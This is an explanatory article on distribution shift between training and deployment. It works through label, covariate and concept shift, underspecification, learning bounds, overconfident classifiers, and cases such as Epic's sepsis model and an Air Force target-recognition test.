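# Distribution shift from training to deployment, and how over-generalised AI recommendations mislead decision makers

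## What changes between training and deployment

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a machine-learning system learned from and the cases it handles in use. It can make a system that did well in testing perform badly, and the people who rely on the system may not notice, because its stated confidence may stay as high as before. This matters most when the output is advice, since a recommendation that was sound in the developers' tests can be wrong in the setting where someone follows it.

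### How a model learns from examples

Many of these systems learn from labelled examples, which pair an input X with the correct output Y. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter. People mark emails as spam or not spam, and the system learns a mapping from email to label that it then applies to new mail. Suppose an army wants to find enemy vehicles in aerial photographs. Analysts cut several thousand small patches out of desert imagery, each with one object in it, and label each patch (X) "target" or "not a target" (Y).

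The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it computes answers for some of the examples, a loss function ℓ scores how bad each answer is, and the training procedure nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the score. It repeats this many times. The quantity that it pushes down is the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

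The army, however, cares about the expected loss over all the cases the detector could ever receive. Nobody can collect all of those cases. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, explains that the average loss over a sample is a practical stand-in.

A model can memorise its training examples, so developers hold back some labelled patches and test the model on them afterwards. If it labels 94% of the held-out patches correctly, it should label about 94% of further patches from the same source correctly. This inference applies only to that source. If every photograph came from one desert in one summer, the training and test patches will both contain any peculiarities of that summer.

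D2L describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added synthetic images from a game-rendering engine to its training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. The same chapter describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and used university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but none of these would help a doctor tell which of two 70-year-old men had the disease.

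### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing of input X and answer Y. The training distribution, P_train(X,Y), describes the cases a system learned from and how often each kind occurred. The deployment distribution, P_deploy(X,Y), describes the cases that arise in use and their frequencies. Distribution shift means that P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_deploy(X,Y). Training and testing both average the loss over P_train, but the errors that harm people occur on cases drawn from P_deploy.

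Distribution shift is also called dataset shift, an older name that comes from Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). That collection opens with a chapter by Amos Storkey on training and test sets that differ. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found the idea in the literature under half a dozen other names and proposed "dataset shift" as the standard term.

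If P_deploy may differ from P_train in any way at all, no method can promise anything. Researchers therefore ask which part of the joint distribution has moved. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(Y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(X|Y) is how likely each input is among cases with a given answer.

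Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the input variables (or "covariates"), while P(Y|X) stays fixed. When the army takes its desert detector north for the winter, the ground is white, the sun is low and snow lies on the hulls. An analyst would label any given patch just as before, so the right answers have not changed. But the model was trained only on desert patches, so training did not correct any errors it makes on snow.

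Developers can compensate for the shift where the two distributions overlap. If 2% of the training patches show snow and 40% of the new ones do, developers can weight each snowy training example by the ratio P_deploy(x)/P_train(x), so that it counts twenty times as heavily. If no training patch showed snow, the denominator is zero and, as D2L notes, the weight would have to be infinite. There would also be no training value of P(Y|X) for snowy patches against which to check whether it had stayed the same. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) describes the existing point-by-point definitions of a change in P(Y|X) as ill-defined in this situation. An input is in-distribution if the training distribution covers it and out-of-distribution otherwise.

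Distribution shift does not require a single out-of-distribution input, though, and label shift shows why. In label shift P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. Back in the desert, the army lends the detector to a unit that watches a quiet stretch of border. Enemy vehicles look as they always did, and so do the rocks, tents and civilian trucks, but targets now make up 1% of the objects instead of 20%. Since neither group has changed its looks, the detector's two rates carry over. It finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of non-targets. For 10,000 objects the results come out like this:

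| | 20% of objects are targets | 1% of objects are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 1,800 | 90 |
| Non-targets present | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 82% | 15% |
| Share of all objects labelled correctly | 94% | 95% |

The model has not changed, but its alerts are now less likely to be correct. Someone who monitored only overall accuracy would see it rise by one percentage point, because most objects are now non-targets and the detector rarely flags those. With these two rates, false alerts outnumber correct ones when targets make up less than about 5% of objects. To make 82% of the border unit's alerts correct again, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to roughly 0.2%.

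In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka gives the civilian example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used on mail that is one-tenth spam. However, his formal definition holds P(Y|X) fixed, as does the closing summary by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, although their numbered definition correctly fixes P(X|Y). This is a mistake because P(Y|X) changes with the proportion of targets, except where the image leaves no doubt about the answer. For example, a blurred shape that has a 50% chance of being a target when 20% of all objects are targets has only about a 4% chance when 1% are.

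Label shift is easy to measure if nothing else has changed. When a share p of objects are targets, the detector flags 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) of all objects. If it flags 5.85% of them, p must be 1%, and finding this out requires no labels from deployment. D2L gives the general version for any number of classes. The calculation assumes that the 90% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate still hold. If snow had raised the false-alarm rate, the equation would give a wrong p, and nothing in the result would reveal the error.

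Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the right answer for the same input changes. Suppose the enemy has lost much of its armour and starts to move troops in the lorries that local hauliers drive, buying up ones that were already on the roads. A photograph of such a lorry used to show a non-target and now often shows a target. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift can occur where a class is relative to some frame of reference, and "target" is a class of that sort, since it depends on whose lorry it is. (A newly built vehicle type would be a messier case, because its pictures would be new inputs as well.)

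This year's photographs of lorries look like last year's, so the photographs alone can't reveal the change. Someone has to check what the lorries are carrying. D2L gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat, but the pictures stay the same. Nobody could tell from the pictures that anything had changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

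Real deployments seldom involve only one kind of shift. A detector moved north will probably encounter snow and a different number of vehicles together, and an enemy who knows about the detector has every reason to change how its own vehicles look. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention satellite and aerial image classifiers that are trained on one season and region and then used in another, and warn that an adversary, such as a spammer, can cause any kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that the assumptions of pure covariate shift and pure label shift have been criticised as insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a combined form that arises when one shift follows the other. A simultaneous change in P(X) and P(Y|X) is worse, and in 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such cases impossible to solve.

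These terms are also not used consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the answer. A vehicle (the answer) causes its photograph (the input), so by their definition the snow would count as concept shift. D2L treats causal direction only as a guide to which assumption is natural, and its example of covariate shift is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. This looser usage is more practical here because it depends only on whether the right answer for a given input has changed.

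### What can shift for a policy

Unlike a detector, which labels its inputs, some systems take actions. These systems learn a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, frequently in a simulator. The system learns by trial and error from a reward instead of being given correct answers. X and Y don't give enough detail to describe this process, which involves a state of the world s, an observation o of that state, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r at each step.

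*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks the joint distribution of such a step into five factors, any of which can differ between training and deployment. Here s₀ is the state at the start of an episode. The examples below use a hypothetical drone whose policy learned to search for vehicles in a desert simulator.

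| What shifts | Factor | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | p(s₀) | It takes off over snow, or over a different road network |
| Observation | p(o given s) | A new camera sits at another angle, so the same scene gives a different picture |
| Policy implementation | p(a given s, o) | The onboard computer rounds numbers more coarsely, and the same learned parameters yield other actions |
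| Dynamics | p(s′ given s, a) | The same command in the same place moves a heavier drone less far |
| Reward | p(r given s, a, s′) | Commanders now value staying hidden above covering ground |

A change in how a scene looks can belong to any of three kinds of shift. Snow on the ground at take-off is part of the starting state, light that changes during the flight is part of the dynamics, and only a change in the sensing itself is an observation shift. A policy that copes with one may fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues re-sorted published results along these lines. On simulated robot-hand tasks, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its training success rate under the hard colour changes and about 35% under the hard moving backgrounds, but 81% when the camera moved a long way. Gaps this large can also occur within a single row of the table. In a driving simulator, a method called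 SVEA did slightly better than in training under mild weather changes but lost 96% of its score on unfamiliar road layouts, although both are starting-state shifts. The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published curves, but reading errors would not explain differences this large.

Two shifts can also mask each other. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and a new camera mirrors the image. The camera shows "left" in 70% of cases both before and after. Anyone who logs only the images will find no change until the agent moves the wrong way.

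A policy's own actions also affect what it encounters next, so it can end up in unfamiliar states even when nothing outside it has changed. Wibowo and colleagues classify differences that come purely from learning as a gap in data coverage rather than as distributional shift.

### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

The harm from any of these shifts depends on what happens to the output. The European Commission, in its non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, classifies outputs by how much humans are involved. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests an action, and in cases such as hiring it is a potential decision that people will evaluate. A decision takes effect with no human intervention, so a recommendation that software applies automatically counts as a decision. For the detector, "this object is a target" is a prediction, "send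 a patrol to this grid square" is a recommendation, and the software dispatching a drone by itself is a decision.

A recommendation depends on assumptions as well as a prediction. "Send a patrol to every alert" makes sense when 82% of alerts are real and sending a patrol matters little compared with missing a vehicle. On the quiet border, about 85% of those patrols would find nothing. If patrols have become dangerous, the advice could be wrong even if the detector performs exactly as tested. The officer who reads the advice may not see any of these assumptions.

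An over-generalised recommendation is advice stated for a wider range of conditions than the training and test evidence covers. The evidence in the example supports sending a patrol to every alert in this desert, in summer, where about one object in five is a target. Advice that leaves out those conditions is over-generalised, even if it happens to work in the snow, because nobody had grounds to expect that it would. Wibowo and colleagues similarly ask researchers to name the components and changes they tested and to claim robustness only for those. By that standard, a data sheet that lists "94% accurate" without the test conditions claims too much.

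## Why a model can fail in new conditions and stay confident

Training lowers a model's average loss on the examples that the developers collected, so the model can learn any pattern that helps with those examples. Suppose nearly every vehicle in the desert photographs had just driven into position and left tyre marks in the sand. A detector that responds to tyre marks would find most of the vehicles. It would also do well on the held-out patches, because they come from the same desert in the same summer. But it would miss vehicles on rocky ground, where they leave no marks.

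Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. It predicts the answer in the training distribution but not in the conditions where people want to use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of the problems of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) are symptoms of shortcut learning. It also points to related problems in comparative psychology and education, which suggests shortcuts may be common to learning systems of all kinds.

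Sometimes the data make a shortcut unavoidable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was good evidence in the training photographs, and the doctors may have known things that a photograph doesn't show, so a model with the lowest possible error on those photographs has to use the ink. But a clinic that wants help with a diagnosis will supply photographs that no doctor has marked yet. Training on more photographs from the same source would not fix this, because the ink would predict cancer in those too.

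The tyre marks pose a different problem. The vehicle is visible in every target patch, so a detector that used only its shape could score just as well as one that used the marks. But nothing in the training data favours the shape over the marks.

### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days and a β of 0.7 per day with two infectious days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. In the standard equations, however, about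 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting guess for D determined which forecast they got.

Neural networks have millions of unknowns instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that sets arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial parameters. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so accuracy within one standard deviation of the average ranged from about 17% to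 22%.

Choosing the copy with the best test score would not have helped. For each kind of image corruption that D'Amour and colleagues examined, the correlation between a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test and on the corrupted photographs was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The seed can also affect how far a model relies on a shortcut. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of BERT, a language model, and trained them to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with matching sentences about a man or a woman, and measured how closely its associations between gender and profession followed US employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, although the recipe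 and the data were the same.

Small, simple models can also fail in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different choice among variants that nearly always occur together. The models were about equally accurate in a mainly British test population, but their accuracy varied far more among people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy rank in the first group was barely related to its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

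So one training run might give the army a detector of vehicle shapes and the next a detector of tyre marks, both 94% accurate. To tell them apart, engineers need to test them on cases where the two patterns disagree, such as vehicles on rock. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress tests" for tests like this, which probe a specific requirement. Because retraining can change which pattern a model learns, a field trial of last year's detector is weak evidence about this year's, even if the engineers changed only the random seed.

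### A limit on deployment error

How bad can it get? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. For every model h in a class H, such as all the networks of one design:

deployment error of h ≤ training-domain error of h + ½d + λ

The training-domain error is the model's expected error on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates. For the desert detector it is about 6%.

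The term λ is the lowest total error that any single model in H achieves across the two domains. If the best network mislabelled 2% of desert patches and 2% of snow patches, λ would be 4%. In D2L's example of cats that become dogs, the correct labels are swapped, so any model's two errors add up to 100% and the limit allows any error rate in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, nobody can expect to find a good model for the new domain by training only on the old one. Concept shift can make λ large, and computing λ requires correct answers from deployment.

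The distance d concerns only the inputs. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs. Half of d is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of models in H. If H contains two detectors that agree on every desert patch and disagree on every snowy one, ½d is 1, or 100%, and the limit again rules out no error rate.

This is another form of underspecification, and the ResNet-50 experiment indicates how large the effect can be. D'Amour and colleagues also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test photographs from the relevant classes and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. If the same definition is extended to many classes, ½d is at least 26 percentage points for that shift.

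The proof compares h with the best joint model. If h is wrong about a deployment case, either the joint model is also wrong or the two models disagree. So the deployment error of h is at most the joint model's deployment error plus the rate at which the two disagree in deployment. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most ½d, and their disagreement rate in training is at most the sum of their training errors. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the joint model's training and deployment errors.

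Suppose the detector's training-domain error is 6%, ½d is 10% and λ is 4%. Its error in the snow can then be at most 20%. It may still be 6%, because a larger distance raises the upper limit without necessarily raising the error. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the distance from unlabelled samples by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, but using a finite sample adds an error term to the limit. For a class with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000, which is low compared with modern networks, and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, this term is about 68 percentage points. The inequality is therefore more useful for explaining what can cause errors in new conditions than for certifying a particular network.

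Reweighting the training examples can't repair a detector that was trained only on desert patches and fails in snow. Two detectors that give the same output on every desert patch have the same weighted loss whatever the weights are, so no choice of weights can favour the one that works in snow.

Training on labelled cases from deployment can narrow the gap between the error a model is trained to minimise and its error in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a blend, with weight α on the deployment error and 1 − α on the training-domain error. The blended error differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With the figures above and α at one half, the limit is 7 points instead of 14. Putting all the weight on a few snowy patches would remove the gap, but the detector would then depend entirely on a tiny sample. The best value of α depends on the number of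 examples from each domain and how far apart the domains are.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A deployed model can perform worse than its developer reported, and the reason can be hard to identify. This happened with a widely used model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital software, sold hundreds of US hospitals the model, which computes a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

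*External Validation* measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients, and about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

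The two evaluations measured different things, so differences between patients may not explain the whole drop at Michigan. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how Epic developed the model. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official surveillance criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

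Part of the problem also resembles the surgical ink. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for the original model's poor results. An antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis because a clinician already suspects an infection, but a warning at that point is much less useful.

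Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. It beat the original everywhere. Its results still varied a good deal from place to place, even though all four sites used the same definition of sepsis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
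| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. The same score also means different things at different sites, so if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, whose patients tend to be more complicated and to develop sepsis later in their stay.

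The four versions compared were not identical, because each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The results therefore don't show how an untuned copy would have performed. The developer's rules also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because no blood count was available in the first hour.

Results from other studies of the original model vary even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUC values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that results for Epic's wider range of prediction models also varied widely in outside hospitals and were lower than Epic's own figures.

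### Why network defences go out of date

Data can differ between places, as it does between hospitals, or change over time in one place, as it does on a computer network. People join and leave the network, their habits change, and attackers write new software because defenders have learned to recognise the old. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, found distribution shift in data for two common security tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware.

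Steier and colleagues' main practical finding is that the age of data matters as well as its quality. This is a problem for developers, who normally improve a model by collecting more examples. If examples from three years ago show attacks that no longer occur, adding them may do little good, and only recent data are useful. They conclude that this limits how well the AI can perform.

They recommend testing a security system on separate segments of its dataset to estimate how quickly old data lose their value. An engineer could train on January's traffic, test on each later month and plot the accuracy. In a hypothetical case where accuracy started at 96%, fell by one point a month and had to stay at or above 90%, the system would need complete retraining after about six months. The estimate assumes that the future will drift at the same pace as the past, and a wholly new type of attack could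 suddenly make that assumption false.

Moving a malware detector to another source of data can harm its performance as much as the passage of time. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes tests of this by researchers at the Polytechnic of Porto. Developers usually evaluate Windows malware detectors on files that closely resemble the training files, but the malware that reaches an organisation's computers comes from other sources, and its makers have often disguised it.

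The size of a shift does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* compares shifts in network-intrusion data and associates failure with unfamiliar attacks rather than with the measured distance between the distributions. This is consistent with Ben-David and colleagues' inequality, in which the distance contributes to an upper bound on the error but does not predict the error itself. If all staff switch to video calls, a network's traffic may look very different but be no harder to defend, while a new attack that the detector misses may make up a tiny share of the traffic.

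### Whether better models solve the problem

Some researchers are more hopeful, because models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. For many of these pairs, the two accuracies rose together so regularly that one predicted the other. If this held everywhere, developers could make a model robust just by improving its accuracy on familiar data.

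D'Amour and colleagues' results support this up to a point. Besides ResNet-50 they tested BiT, a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger collection of photographs. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation among retrained copies in brackets:

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
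| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

A gain of ten points on ordinary photographs came with gains of 26 to 42 points on the harder ones. Among copies of the same model, though, a slightly better score on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to the other scores, and BiT's copies still varied between 5 and 19 times as much on the harder photographs as on the ordinary test set. The two findings are compatible because changing the design and the data moves all the scores by large amounts. Changing the seed barely moves the ordinary test score but changes behaviour that that score doesn't constrain.

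The relationship also has exceptions across designs. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. The tissue-slide result is worrying because a new hospital is a typical place to deploy a model. Where the relationship does hold, it predicts lower accuracy in the new conditions but doesn't prevent the drop.

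Broad training helps partly because it leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar to the model. If a classifier is trained on hundreds of millions of photographs, some of them probably show snow, so a winter deployment that is out-of-distribution for the army's detector may be in-distribution for the larger model. But broad training also makes the model's limits harder to find, because nobody can easily list what such a large collection leaves out.

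The strongest recent evidence that frontier models can cope with new environments comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that the model has not seen before and whose rules it must work out by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September 2026 the foundation measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects models to the environments and allows their scores to be compared like for like.

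The score isn't conclusive evidence about deployed systems, though. The environments are new, but one organisation builds them in one format, and developers had half a year to prepare for that format. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own context-management features, so the result depends heavily on the software around the model. The score also doesn't measure whether the system can detect its own failures. Many deployed models are also very different from Astra. The second Epic model, for example, is a collection of decision trees, and its predictions don't improve when a new frontier model is released.

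### Why confidence does not fall

Lower accuracy would be much less dangerous if the model's confidence fell with it. Often it doesn't, and the reason lies partly in how classifiers compute confidence. The detector produces a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and users read the largest as the model's confidence. With two classes it depends only on the gap g between the scores:

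confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The usual training loss for an example is minus the natural logarithm of the share given to the correct answer. For an example that the model gets right, the figures are:

| Gap between scores | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

Each increase in the gap lowers the loss a little further, so training keeps favouring larger gaps on examples the model already gets right.

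Softmax shares must add up to 1, so they cannot show that an image resembles neither class. Suppose the detector gives a snow-covered boulder a score of −10 for "target" and −14 for "not a target". Both scores are very low, but the gap of 4 between them is enough for the detector to report a target with 98% confidence.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make the gap larger. Suppose a detector relies only on the contrast between an object and the ground. In the desert patches it was trained on, contrast runs from 0 to 2, and the detector has learned to calculate the gap in favour of "target" as 2 × (contrast − 1). At a contrast of 2, the top of that range, the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. Dark rocks on snow might have a contrast of 5. The detector would use the same formula, get a gap of 8, and classify a rock as a vehicle with 99.97% confidence.

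Real networks are more complicated, but many behave the same way far from their data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes its scores by a linear formula within each. An input that moves outwards along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rates, one class's lead over the others keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%.

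The theorem shows that ReLU networks don't, by default, give low confidence on strange inputs. But it concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, and pixels have a maximum brightness, so it can't show that the detector will be overconfident about any particular photograph of snow.

Developers often try to correct a model's confidence after training. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. If that constant is 2, a gap of 4 becomes 2 and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. But the held-out patches also come from the desert. The rock with a gap of 8 now has a gap of 4, and the detector still reports a target with 98% confidence. With any fixed constant, a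 large enough gap will still produce high confidence.

D'Amour and colleagues found a medical case in which good calibration did not carry over to a new type of camera. They trained ten versions of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data. Their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in the training data. A hospital that compared their calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either version.

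Calibration can fail even when every input resembles the training data. On the quiet border, the blurred shape is far less likely to be a target than before, but the detector still outputs a 50% probability because the picture is the same.

Language models apply softmax to each successive word, so a high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the finished answer is probably true. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, each answered fewer than 10% correctly, and their calibration errors exceeded 80% because they were usually confident in their wrong answers. The test exaggerates the problem, since it consists of questions that leading models had already failed, and newer models answer many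 more of them correctly. Still, the confidence that GPT-4o and o1 stated gave almost no indication that these questions were beyond them.

D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging the predictions of many retrained copies of a model can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so these averages are also useful for detecting those inputs.

### The Air Force target-recognition test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a case close to the army example. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program started with sensor data on one surface-to-surface missile, viewed at an angle. It then received data from a second sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly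 above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

If both figures describe the same set of answers, a user who trusted the reported confidence would have expected 90 of every 100 answers to be correct, but only 25 were. A two-class softmax gives 90% when the two class scores differ by only about 2.2, so the program could have been this misleading without extreme scores.

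This is an official's spoken account, not a published study. The official did not give the number of images, define accuracy or explain how the program expressed its confidence. The 90% could be the program's average confidence across its answers or a single estimate of its overall success rate. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which of them caused the failure. The case illustrates confident failure well, but it gives no basis for applying the 25% figure to other targeting systems.

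Later retellings have changed some of these details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the missile a surface-to-air missile and the confidence a "90% confidence interval", which is a different statistical idea. Military Times writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Training on overhead images would probably have improved the program's accuracy from that angle, and with enough labelled examples engineers could also have corrected its stated confidence. Correcting only the confidence would have lowered it to about 25%, which matches the program's accuracy but still leaves it wrong three times out of four. More images are not always easy to get. As Defense One points out, armed forces may have plenty of one type of imagery and very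 little of any other, and Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images, but models can learn shortcuts from these too, as the roadside detector did when it learned a game engine's texture.

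## How learned policies fail when they move from simulator to reality

A policy's mistakes affect what it encounters next, which makes acting harder than predicting even when the weather, the sensors and the vehicle stay the same. The Air Force's target-recognition program did not have this problem. It only labelled images, so a wrong answer about one missile did not change the next image it received.

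### How one error leads to the next

The effect is easiest to see in imitation learning, where developers record an expert's actions and train a policy to predict them, much as they would train a classifier. Suppose a skilled pilot flies the army's search drone along desert roads, and a network learns to reproduce the pilot's steering from the camera image. The pilot keeps the road in the middle of the picture, so nearly all the training images show it there. If the network steers slightly too far left, the road moves near the edge of the picture, where the recordings rarely show it, so the next command is more likely to be wrong. Another error moves the road further out of view. After a few seconds the drone may be over open desert, and the recordings don't show how to get back.

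Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. Then:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the expected extra loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if each error lost one step and had no further effect. The formula's upper bound is 10.

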